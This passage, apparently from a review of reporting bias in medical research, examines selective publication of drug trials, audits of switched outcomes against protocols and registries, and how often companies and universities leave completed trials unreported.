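| Newer antidepressants, for depression | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Antipsychotics, for schizophrenia | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Antidepressants, for anxiety | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Of the 75 unsuccessful trials, 38 had no journal article and 24 had an article that made them look successful. A reader of the journals could have recognised the other 13 as unsuccessful.

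That ratio depends heavily on how one counts pooled articles. De Vries and colleagues searched such articles for the missing antidepressant trials. Of the 105 trials in their set, which covered 16 drugs, 51 were not positive. Only nine of the 51 were absent from the literature, while 21 appeared solely in pooled articles and 21 had articles of their own. By contrast, just two of the 54 positive trials appeared solely in pooled articles.

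A company can therefore say truthfully that it has published most of its failures, and the drug maker Eli Lilly made this kind of argument in 2008. But the pooled articles are poor evidence of openness. De Vries's team found 107 that included at least one trial without an article of its own, and only four of them gave separate results for those trials on the original question of whether the drug beat placebo. Most dealt with other matters, such as side effects or the drug's effect in particular groups of patients. Eighty-eight reached conclusions favourable to the drug, and the five unfavourable conclusions all concerned safety. Ninety-seven had at least one author who worked for a drug company. One trial of duloxetine (Cymbalta) appeared in 44 articles.

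A doctor cannot tell from an article that combines a trial's results with those of four others whether that trial succeeded, so for the doctor it is as good as unpublished. But a regulator checking whether companies obeyed a rule to publish would have to count the trial as published. Such a rule would leave most of these failures hidden unless it also required companies to report the result for each trial's planned outcome.

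### Drugs of every kind

Reporting bias also occurs outside psychiatry. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, collected examples from 40 medical conditions, involving about 50 interventions (drugs, operations, diagnostic tests and preventive measures). Because they gathered known cases, their review shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

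Estimating how often selective publication occurs requires a sample that was not chosen for its problems. In *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008) examined the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002 for any condition. The 33 applications contained 164 trials of effectiveness, and 128 of them (78 percent) had a usable publication by 2006 or 2007, about five years after approval. The odds of publication were nearly five times as high for trials with a favourable primary outcome, but there were so few unfavourable trials that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 17.

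The FDA's reviews listed 179 primary outcomes for the published trials, and 138 of these appeared in the journal articles. (The study first gave this number as 155, which Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2009) corrected in *Correction*.) Authors left out 20 of the 43 outcomes that had not favoured the drug (47 percent) and 21 of the other 136 (15 percent). They added 15 primary outcomes that were not in the reviews and that favoured the drug. Among the 99 trials for which both the FDA and the article stated a conclusion, nine conclusions had changed, all in the drug's favour.

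Three-quarters of these trials had favourable primary outcomes to begin with, compared with about half of the antidepressant trials. That left a smaller share of results to hide, which is one reason to be careful about applying the antidepressant figures to medicine as a whole.

Comparing regulators' files with journal articles can't by itself show who keeps failed trials out of print, but Rising and colleagues also have other evidence. They wrote to investigators and companies about the missing trials, and the investigators' replies suggested that nobody had submitted the work to a journal. One investigator described repeated efforts that failed because the researcher and the company were never free at the same time. Rising and colleagues also cite a study of 1,107 manuscripts at three large medical journals, in which statistically significant results did not improve a manuscript's chance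 of acceptance. This evidence points to sponsors and authors more than to editors. Still, authors who expect a rejection may not submit, so journals could influence which trials are published without rejecting any papers.

### Putting the missing data back

In *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012) added data that only the FDA had to published meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) of nine drugs from the same group of new drugs. This lowered estimates of benefit as often as it raised them. Of the 41 estimates they recalculated, 19 fell, 19 rose and three stayed the same. The typical change was 11 percent among those that fell and 13 percent among those that rose. They had expected the benefits to shrink, as should happen if companies mostly withhold bad results.

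This is the strongest evidence against treating every missing result as bad news, but it doesn't overturn the antidepressant findings, for several reasons. Hart's team recalculated the outcomes in existing meta-analyses, and the FDA had treated only about a quarter of those as primary, so many of the added figures came from less important measurements. Several estimates came from the same drug and were not independent. For aripiprazole (Abilify), the benefit fell by 53 percent on one scale of psychotic symptoms and rose by 166 percent on another that covers many of the same symptoms, which looks more like noise than a property of the drug. Hart's team also had to exclude 15 of the 24 drugs with unpublished data because nobody had published a suitable meta-analysis.

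The expected pattern did appear in psychiatry, where four of the five estimates for two antipsychotics and a dementia drug fell by 22 to 53 percent. The only estimate of harm in the set, for an eczema cream, rose.

Hart and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict from the published data whether the missing data will raise or lower an estimate. A reader who cuts every drug's estimated effect by a third because of the antidepressant studies will underestimate some effects and overestimate others.

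*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010), a review by Dirk Eyding and colleagues, combined published trials of the antidepressant reboxetine with unpublished data from its manufacturer, Pfizer. Data on 74 percent of the 4,098 patients in the 13 trials were unpublished. In the combined data, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than patients on placebo, and they did worse than patients on SSRIs. The review calls the drug "ineffective and potentially harmful". The published data had overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115 percent and understated its harms.

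Reviewers had a related problem with oseltamivir (Tamiflu), a Roche flu drug that governments stockpiled during the 2000s. The case that it prevented serious complications relied on an article that pooled ten of Roche's trials, only two of which had been published in full in journals. Reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the complete reports and received them in 2013 after years of argument. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and that the trials had not shown that it kept patients out of hospital.

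Both cases came to light because reviewers obtained data from the company itself. The FDA never approved reboxetine, so a researcher reading the agency's reviews of approved drugs would not have found it.

### What the comparison can't detect

Regulators' files omit most trials that companies run after a drug goes on sale, and the published comparisons cover drugs that won approval. The comparisons focus on whether drugs work and give much less information about side effects.

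The FDA's reviews are an imperfect record. They are summaries written by agency staff, with no standard format and some passages blacked out, and Hart's team could not tell whether they contained everything in the companies' reports. For most trials the sponsor does the underlying analysis, though the agency's statisticians check it.

The regulator's verdict on a trial can also change. Iloperidone's first three trials enrolled patients with schizophrenia or a related illness, schizoaffective disorder. The FDA found one of the three positive and asked for another trial in schizophrenia alone. The company ran it successfully, but the agency refused approval in 2008 because the drug still lacked two positive trials in that group. After the company appealed, FDA staff reanalysed the three old trials using only the patients with schizophrenia. One trial that had missed significance now reached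 it, which gave the drug its second success, and the trial that had originally been positive no longer was. The FDA approved iloperidone in 2009. Researchers comparing journal articles with the FDA's results have to choose which of the two analyses to use.

Comparing regulators' files with journal articles also does not reveal favourable design or falsified data, because they affect both records equally. If a clinic invents patients' scores, the company sends the same scores to the FDA and the journal, so the records agree. The comparison measures only the bias introduced between the file and the article. Inspectors sometimes catch problems that it cannot detect. In one trial of aripiprazole, the FDA excluded all the data from a site whose investigator it had disqualified after allegations of research misconduct and a criminal conviction.

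The comparison would, however, expose a company that gave the regulator accurate numbers and the journals false ones, and the researchers found little sign of that. For the published antipsychotic trials, the average effect was 0.47 in the FDA's data and 0.48 in the journals. In the 11 antidepressant articles that contradicted the FDA, the authors had departed from the planned methods and emphasized a different result. Sponsors could make a drug look better by choosing which results to publish, without altering the numbers.

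### What is left of the benefit

In the complete record, each of the 12 older antidepressants still beat placebo, with an average effect of 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35). If patients' scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen patient on the drug will do better than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 59 percent of the time. The journals' figure of 0.41 would make it about 61 percent. The correction seems slight, but the benefit was modest to begin with, and a doctor has to weigh it against side effects that the drug causes whether or not it works.

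Researchers who rely on the inflated figure also design new trials that are too small to detect the true effect reliably. A researcher who expects an effect of 0.41 and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it would enrol about 93 patients in each group. If the true effect is 0.31, that trial has only a 56 percent chance of detecting it, and the researcher would have needed about 163 patients per group. If the results of such trials also stay out of the journals, the next researcher will start from the same inflated figure.

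## Audits that compare planned outcomes with reported ones

Regulators' files cover only drugs that a company wants to sell. Most trials of operations, psychotherapies or older drugs have no such file, but researchers can often find the planned outcomes in a protocol kept by an ethics committee or in a public registry, and compare them with the outcomes in the published article. These audits include trials with and without company funding, so they can also show whether outcome switching is more common in company-funded trials.

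### How an audit works

The auditor finds the earliest record of the plan, ideally a protocol or registry entry from before the first patient joined, and lists the planned outcomes, noting which is primary. The auditor then reads the article and its appendices and marks each outcome as reported, omitted, demoted from primary to secondary, promoted from secondary to primary, or added (in the article but not in the plan). Many auditors also count a change in when an outcome was measured, because authors who measured symptoms at six visits could report the visit with the best result.

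*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, describes a trial of a device that treats tremor with focused ultrasound. The trial's registry entry named the severity of complications as the primary outcome and listed tremor, over about 12 months, as a secondary one. The article's primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. An auditor would record an omitted primary outcome, a promoted secondary outcome and a change of timing. These discrepancies show that the trial's main focus changed from safety to effectiveness, but not that the device fails or that the authors meant to mislead anyone.

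The result of an audit depends on which version of the registry entry the auditor reads. Researchers can edit an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time, though the site keeps the old versions. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 audits. Those that used the current entry found discrepancies in a median of 26 percent of trials, compared with 41 percent for those that used the entry from before enrolment. Jones's team inferred that researchers often edit the entry afterwards to match the article.

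For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) retrieved every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres and compared 292 of the trials with their articles. In 41 of the 292 (14 percent), the researchers had changed the primary outcome in the registry and the final entry agreed with the article, so an auditor who read only that entry would have missed the change.

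Auditors also have to use judgement, because many articles don't say which outcome is primary. When two members of Holst's team independently compared the same entries and articles, their agreement scored 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Any single audit's percentage is therefore rough.

### From Danish protocols to public registries

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, were the first to compare planned and reported outcomes in a representative set of trials. They searched the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg from 1994 and 1995 and found protocols for 274 randomised trials, 102 of which had led to journal articles by 2003. Those 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total, with a median of 27 per trial, which gave researchers many to choose from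 when they published.

Eighty-two of the trials named a primary outcome in the protocol, the article or both. In 51 of them (62 percent), the primary outcomes in the two documents differed. The authors had demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. They had promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12 trials, and in 11 they had introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. Some trials had more than one kind of change. None of the articles mentioned the changes.

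Chan's team also asked the authors whether they had left any planned comparisons unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but in all 42 cases the protocol or the article's methods section listed outcomes for which the article gave no results. Some of these authors may have forgotten details of a trial that was several years old, and others may have read the question narrowly. An auditor who relied on their answers would still have missed most of the omissions. The most common reasons authors gave for leaving out results on whether the treatment worked were that the result was not significant, that it was clinically unimportant and that the journal lacked space. Authors surveyed for *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* gave the same reasons.

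After leading journals made registration a condition of publication, auditors could see a trial's plan without an ethics committee's permission. In *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) looked up the registry entries for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in high-ranking journals in 2008. Only 147 had been registered before the trial ended with a clearly stated primary outcome. Eighty-nine had no entry, and 45 were registered after the trial ended. In 46 of the 147 (31 percent), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one.

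Later reviews found similar rates. The median among the 27 audits that Jones and colleagues reviewed was also 31 percent, although individual audits ranged from 0 percent (none of 66 trials) to 100 percent (one of one). The 2023 review pooled 70 audits of primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies, and put the share with a discrepancy between 29 and 37 percent. Later audits did not find lower rates than earlier ones. The audits varied so much that a new one could find anything from 10 to 68 percent, according to the review.

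Nearly all of these studies were randomised trials. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who got a treatment in ordinary care and compare them with people who did not, which leaves more room for choice in the analysis. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, an audit in the BMJ, covered 124 such studies registered within a month of starting, between 2014 and 2016. Researchers had switched outcomes in 60 of them (48 percent) and explained why in only two of those 60. Song, Jespersen and colleagues, whose team includes Chan, had presented what appears to be an earlier version at a conference on peer review.

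The BMJ audit also found that only 30 of the 124 registry entries fully specified the primary outcome, including the measurement, the time point and how the researchers would summarise the results. An entry that lists only "depression" is compatible with almost any depression result, so the researchers can choose the best one without creating a discrepancy for the auditor to find.

### Which way the changes point

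Changed outcomes are evidence of bias only if the changes tend to favour attractive results, and Chan's audit was equivocal on this. Among the 51 trials with discrepancies, the changes favoured statistically significant primary outcomes in 16 and nonsignificant ones in 14. They went both ways in 11, and the direction was unclear in the remaining 10. The count may understate the bias, because it treated all significant results alike, whichever group they favoured. Dropping a significant result that favoured the control group would have counted as a change favouring nonsignificance.

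Chan's team found clearer evidence when it examined all outcomes, not just the primary ones. Authors were more likely to give full figures for significant results. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was significant, which would correspond to full reporting of 71 percent of significant outcomes and 50 percent of the others.

Later audits have mostly found that changes to primary outcomes also tend to favour significant results. Mathieu's team could assess the direction of the change in 23 of its 46 discrepant trials, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result. The same was true of 44 of 57 in the BMJ audit of cohort studies. Across the audits that Jones reviewed, the median share favouring significance was 50 percent. That figure is probably too low, because auditors often can't determine the direction when the article omits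 the planned outcome.

Seven audits in the 2023 review, covering 405 studies in total, also recorded whether each study had significant results. Studies with discrepancies were, if anything, slightly less likely to have them, which is some evidence against a simple account in which authors switch outcomes to turn failed trials into successful ones. This could happen if authors change outcomes mainly when the planned one fails, and the change produces a significant result only some of the time.

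In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues tried to measure how much the changes matter. They took a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2015 and found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389. Among the 338 trials for which they could calculate effects, those with a change reported effects 16 percent larger, measured by odds ratio. That is a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations, by the conversion the team used for continuous outcomes. About 30 percent of the 338 trials had changes, so even if switching caused the whole difference, it would have raised the average effect across all of them by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

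The changes may not have caused the difference. When Chen's team excluded trials that compared more than two groups, the difference shrank to 4 percent, which chance could easily explain. Trials with changes also differed in other ways. For example, they more often randomised whole groups of people, such as all the patients of a clinic, instead of individuals (9 percent against 3 percent). However, adjusting for such differences did not reduce the gap.

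### What company documents add

An ordinary audit can show that an outcome was left out, but usually not what the result was. Lawsuits have sometimes given researchers both the protocol and the company's own report of the results.

Gabapentin (Neurontin) is an epilepsy drug that Parke-Davis, later part of Pfizer, promoted for conditions for which the FDA had not approved it. *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (Vedula, Bero and colleagues, 2009) used internal documents on 20 trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Twelve of the trials were published, and in eight of those the published primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol. The 12 protocols listed 21 primary outcomes, of which the articles left out six and reported four as secondary. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the articles, 12 were new.

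The company's documents also showed that whenever the planned primary outcome had not reached significance, the company either did not publish the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome. Of the eight published trials that reported a significant advantage for gabapentin, five had a different primary outcome from the one planned.

Study 329 is the best-known single case. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) against placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. The 2001 article presented paroxetine as effective and safe for this age group. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced all the drafts, with limited input from the academics named on the article. GSK sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents,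 a use the FDA had not approved.

Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, compared the published article on a trial of paroxetine for depression with company documents that a lawsuit had made public. The protocol had named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on any of them. The company had also tested at least 19 other outcomes, bringing the total to at least 27. Four of these favoured paroxetine, and the article based its claim of effectiveness on those four. Because measures of depression are correlated, an ineffective drug is more likely to succeed on four of them by chance than it would be if the outcomes were independent.

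In 2015 Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues independently reanalysed the trial according to its protocol, under an initiative to publish abandoned or misreported trials. *Restoring Study 329* again found no significant benefit from paroxetine. Patients on the drug improved by 10.7 points on the Hamilton scale and patients on placebo by 9.1.

Checking the safety findings required the original forms on which doctors recorded events, which the reanalysis team had for 34 percent of the patients. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the team found that the company had put some events in categories that were too mild, such as "mood lability" for what the team judged to be suicidal behaviour or thoughts. Comparing the protocol with the article would have exposed the switch of outcomes but not the miscoded events, which made the published count of harms wrong. The forms alone can't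 show whether the company miscoded the events deliberately.

### Asking journals to correct the record

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They went further than earlier auditors by sending the journal a letter for publication whenever a trial's reported outcomes did not match the planned ones. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting guidelines that asks authors to report every planned outcome and to declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

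The team used a protocol from before the trial if it could find one, and otherwise a registry entry. If an article openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. At least three people checked each trial, and the checking took between one and seven hours per trial.

| Journal | Trials | With a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
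|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| JAMA | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 67 | 29 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 5.4 | 23 of 58 (40%) |

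Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87 percent) needed a letter. This is much higher than the usual 31 percent because it includes secondary outcomes and additions as well as primary outcomes. Thirteen trials (19 percent) left out a planned primary outcome.

The journals whose trials most often had a public protocol also reported the most primary outcomes correctly. Authors may report more carefully when anyone can check the protocol. But when there was no public protocol, the team had to rely on registry entries, which are shorter and vaguer, and this may be why it found more discrepancies at some journals. The audit covered only five journals, two of which published a handful of trials, so it is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

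The New England Journal and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet gave readers two weeks to write in, then took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. The Annals and the BMJ published all of theirs online immediately. The BMJ formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, the only such correction among the 58 trials. The Annals corrected another article's statement that readers could get the protocol on request. When Goldacre's team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

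Editors at the Annals argued in a long published criticism that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that a plan is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre's team replied that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them. The Annals editors also said that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that auditors should use protocols. The team answered that it had used protocols wherever it could, but none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol that predated the trial.

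The New England Journal and JAMA both said that they lacked space to report every planned outcome. Lack of space does not easily explain why the average article added 5.4 undisclosed, unplanned outcomes. The New England Journal also pointed out that readers could compare the documents, and said of CONSORT that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply".

Some disputes were about a single outcome. One hepatitis C trial had planned to test for the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The New England Journal told journalists that the article reported this result, but the result it pointed to came from the fourth week of treatment, when patients were still taking the drugs. The team had catalogued 756 discrepancies, and it accepted two complaints of miscoding, both from trialists.

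A stronger objection came from editors and trialists who said that the discrepancies did not change a trial's main conclusions. Goldacre's team had chosen not to judge this, so that editors could not dismiss the letters as opinion. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the 58 trials would mislead a doctor. A missing secondary outcome in a large trial with a clear primary result may matter very little. The team answered that editors who tolerate harmless changes will also let harmful ones through.

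Twenty teams of trialists replied to the 23 published letters, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies in a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*. The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for hard-to-treat high blood pressure, said they had settled all their outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Goldacre's team replied that CONSORT requires authors to report any change to outcomes made after a trial starts. The team also found two different sets of outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov, from February and July 2015, and a protocol from June that matched neither.

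The investigators have a point about bias, because people who don't know which group did better can't easily pick the outcome that makes a drug look good. Changing an outcome at that stage therefore introduces much less bias than changing it after the results are known. But readers can judge this only if the article mentions the change.

Another group, which had measured depression and anxiety at several visits over two years, objected that the auditors exaggerated the problem by counting each visit as a separate outcome. CONSORT does count them separately, and the rule makes sense, because authors could otherwise report only the visit with the best result. But the auditors counted 21 "added" outcomes in this trial, although its article reported the whole series of visits. The average of 5.4 additions per trial is therefore a weaker measure of bias than the share of primary outcomes that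 authors reported correctly.

### Declared changes and silent ones

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome. A test may prove impossible to carry out at some hospitals, or new research may show that it does not measure what researchers thought it did. The most important question is whether the people who made the change had seen the results by treatment group. Readers can ask this if the article reports the change with its date and reason, but they won't know to ask if the article doesn't mention it.

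If authors look at the data and then choose the outcome that worked, the published effect is inflated by the same amount whether or not they declare the change. Declaring it only allows readers to discount the effect.

Most articles do not disclose these changes. The 2023 review estimated that between 4 and 19 percent of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. In Holst's German sample, the primary outcome had changed at some point in 161 of the 292 trials, and two articles disclosed this. Many of these changes were minor, such as a more precise definition, but 67 trials had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, 222 of 466 articles disagreed wholly or partly with the registry on primary outcomes, and four gave specific reasons.

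Trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic did better. Nineteen of the 87 registry entries in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* had a changed primary outcome, and researchers justified eight of the changes in their publications. Perhaps they found it easier to admit a change when everyone expected plans to change.

Registry histories can show when a change happened, which helps to separate harmless changes from suspicious ones. Among the 1,746 German trials, 66 had a major change to a primary outcome while the trial was running, 49 had one between completion and the publication of results, and 36 had one after publication. A change after completion is more suspicious because the researchers could have known the results by then, although some may only have corrected an entry that was wrong from the start.

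Peer reviewers could ask about such changes before an article appears. The 2023 review describes an experiment in which journals sent reviewers the registry information for the trials they were assessing, but this did not reduce discrepancies.

### Industry-funded trials are not worse

Most audits that compare funders find no more discrepancies in industry-funded trials than in others, and some find fewer. Eight of the nine such audits in Jones's review found no significant difference. The ninth, which covered 85 trials of five drug classes, found that industry-funded trials were less likely to have a discrepancy. The 2023 review pooled 22 comparisons covering 2,623 studies and estimated that industry-funded studies were 9 to 39 percent less likely to have one. In Chen's sample, the primary outcome changed in 26 of 132 trials with purely commercial funding (20 percent) and 49 of 132 with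 public funding (37 percent).

Two audits, by contrast, suggest that discrepancies are more common in industry-funded trials. Chan and colleagues found that industry was the only funder of 61 percent of the Danish trials with discrepancies and 49 percent of those without, but with so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. Holst's team found that the odds of a discrepant registry entry were more than three times as high for industry-sponsored trials as for others.

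The German result may reflect how companies keep records. A company with staff who update its registry entries will leave more visible changes than a university researcher who registers a trial and never updates the entry. The company's final entry will also match its article more often, so the trial will look better to an auditor who reads only that entry. This could explain part of why industry trials do well in audits, but not all of it, because Chen's team compared articles with the outcomes first registered and still found fewer changes in commercial trials.

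Companies also have lawyers, regulators and detailed protocols to keep them to a plan, whereas an academic who needs a publishable result may have none of these. Chen's team raised a possibility less flattering to companies, that they often don't publish trials in which the primary outcome has changed. Audits start from published articles, so those trials wouldn't count against the companies.

Outcome switching thus seems to be widespread in medical research, and companies do it about as often as others, or somewhat less. It biases the evidence on sponsored drugs, as the gabapentin trials show, but the audits give little reason to think that it explains why sponsored trials favour the sponsor more than other trials do. However, the comparisons between funders count discrepancies of every kind, so a company's changes could still favour its product more often than a university's changes favour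 the treatment it tests.

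## Completed trials that were never reported

Audits of outcome switching start from published articles, so they can't count trials that never led to one. To find those, researchers list trials that have ended, allow the sponsors time to report, and then search journals or registries for results. The nonpublication rate is the share of this list, called a cohort, with no public results. This method shows how often companies and universities leave trials unreported, but usually not what those trials found.

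### Building a cohort

Ross, Mulvey and colleagues (2009), in *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov*, found articles for 311 of 677 completed trials, or 46 percent. They started with 7,515 completed trials on the American registry, leaving out phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. They took a random tenth and excluded any trial that had ended after 2005, so that sponsors had at least two years to publish. Two researchers independently looked for an article on each trial, first in the registry entry, then in Medline by registration number, and then by treatment, condition and investigator. If they found nothing, they emailed the trial's contact up to three times.

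The measured publication rate depends on how hard researchers search. The registry cited an article for only 96 of those 311 trials, so someone who relied on it alone would have put the overall publication rate at 14 percent. A French survey, *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, compared an automatic tracker with a manual search for 93 studies run by Rennes University Hospital. The tracker found results for 10 of them. The manual search, which included searching databases and writing to investigators, found the main results of 36 studies and secondary results of another 18.

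The share of trials found to be published also depends on how long after completion researchers look for articles. In the cohort that Ross's team followed, sponsors had published 61 percent of the trials that ended before 2004 but 42 percent of those that ended in 2005. Differences like these help explain why the published share varies so much between cohorts. *A systematic review of the processes used to link clinical trial registrations* covers 43 cohorts, in which researchers found articles for 4 to 76 percent of the registered trials, with a median of 47 percent.

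### Companies publish less but post more

In studies that count journal articles, companies publish a smaller share of their trials than universities do. In the 2009 study, 40 percent of industry trials had been published, compared with 47 percent of government trials and 56 percent of trials by universities, foundations and similar bodies. Rates varied widely among companies. Merck had published 13 of its 14 trials in the sample, GlaxoSmithKline nine of 34 and Novartis seven of 27.

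Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* (2024) combines 204 reports on 165,135 trials, of which 53 percent had led to a journal article. The odds of publication were 2.13 times as high for trials without industry funding as for trials with it. If 45 percent of industry-funded trials were published, for example, that ratio would mean about 64 percent of the others were.

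A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not they also publish an article. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) identified 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law probably covered. Sponsors posted results on time for 13.4 percent of these trials, and had posted results for 38.3 percent by September 2013.

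Duke Health's *Clinical Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public* (2015) gives the share of trials with results reported on time as 17 percent for industry trials, 8.1 percent for those funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 5.7 percent for those funded by universities and other government bodies. By the end of the study, the shares with reported results were 41.5, 38.9 and 27.7 percent. The comparison probably understates how well companies obeyed the law, because Anderson's team reviewed a sample of the trials and judged that 45 percent of the industry ones had not been required to report, compared with 6 percent of the NIH's.

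The gap between commercial and non-commercial sponsors was much wider in Europe, where a guideline requires sponsors to post the results of almost all drug trials after phase 1. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, examined 7,274 trials whose results were due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1 percent of their trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0 percent. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers had to exclude the 29 percent of trials listed as finished that had no completion date, and few of those had results.

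*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) measured reporting in the United States after new rules had clarified which trials the law covered. Of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, sponsors had posted results for 40.9 percent on time and 63.8 percent overall. A company's odds of reporting were 1.6 times those of a university or other private non-profit sponsor, and its odds of reporting on time were three times as high. These ratios are adjusted for other differences, including how many trials each sponsor had registered, which itself made a large difference. US government agencies had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4 percent.

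*Publication and reporting of clinical trial results* (Chen, Desai and colleagues, 2016) counted both articles and registry results for 4,347 trials, all led by staff at 51 American academic medical centres. The trials had ended between October 2007 and September 2010, and the search took place in 2014. It found some result for 66.5 percent of them, but for only 35.9 percent within two years of completion. The two-year rate ranged from 16 to 55 percent across centres. *Getting our house in order*, an audit of trials at Oxford, found a similar gap, as the auditors could find no publication for 37 of the 112 trials that had ended at least a year earlier.

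| Cohort | Trials | What counted as a result | Time allowed | No result found | Companies compared with universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 677 | Journal article | 2 years or more | 54% | 60% missing against 44% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | US registry | 1 year or more | 62% | 59% missing against 72% |
| Chen, Desai and colleagues | 4,347 | Either | Over 3 years | 33% | Academic centres only |
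| Goldacre and colleagues | 7,274 | EU registry | 1 year or more | 50% | 32% missing against 89% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | US registry | 1 year or more | 36% | Companies' odds of reporting 1.6 times as high |
| Cochrane | 165,135 | Journal article | Varied | 47% | Companies' odds of publishing about half as high |

(The university column includes other non-commercial sponsors, and the Cochrane comparison sets industry funding against all other funding.)

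The ranking probably reverses because companies already have staff who file documents with regulators, and these staff can file registry results too. Academics build careers on articles and gain little from filling in a registry form. At the American academic centres, 57 percent of trials had led to an article and 27 percent had results on the registry.

A trial with no results in a registry may therefore have results that are easy to find elsewhere. Goldacre's team searched for a random 100 of the European trials with no posted results, and found journal articles for 46 and results in other documents for five. If the same proportion held for all such trials, about three-quarters of the cohort had a public result somewhere. The 11 percent figure for non-commercial sponsors counts only results posted on the register, and greatly understates how much they make public.

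Sponsors that post results on a registry must fill in standard tables for the planned outcomes, and DeVito and colleagues cite comparisons in which these tables were often more complete than the corresponding articles. A company that posts its results but never writes an article still gives researchers a good deal of information, although doctors who read only journals won't see it.

Industry-funded trials don't have the highest reporting rate in every field, even on the combined count. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found that 64.0 percent of NIH-funded cancer trials reported results, compared with 55.8 percent of industry-funded ones. The rate was lower still for trials with other academic or non-profit funding.

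### Figures and enforcement since 2025

Recent figures show that reporting has improved, but a gap persists between private and public sponsors. *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), an editorial in the French drug bulletin *Prescrire*, reports that among trials that ended in France in 2021, 69 percent of private-sector trials and 21 percent of public-sector ones had results in registries three years later. The Paris public hospitals have promised to post results for all the trials they fund by 2028.

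Some American universities now report trial results much more often. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* compares trials that ended between 2014 and 2017 with those in the 2016 study of academic centres. The share of trials with results on the registry within two years rose from 3 to 39 percent at Stanford and from 6 to 30 percent at UCLA. The small increases at UC San Francisco and UC Irvine could be due to chance.

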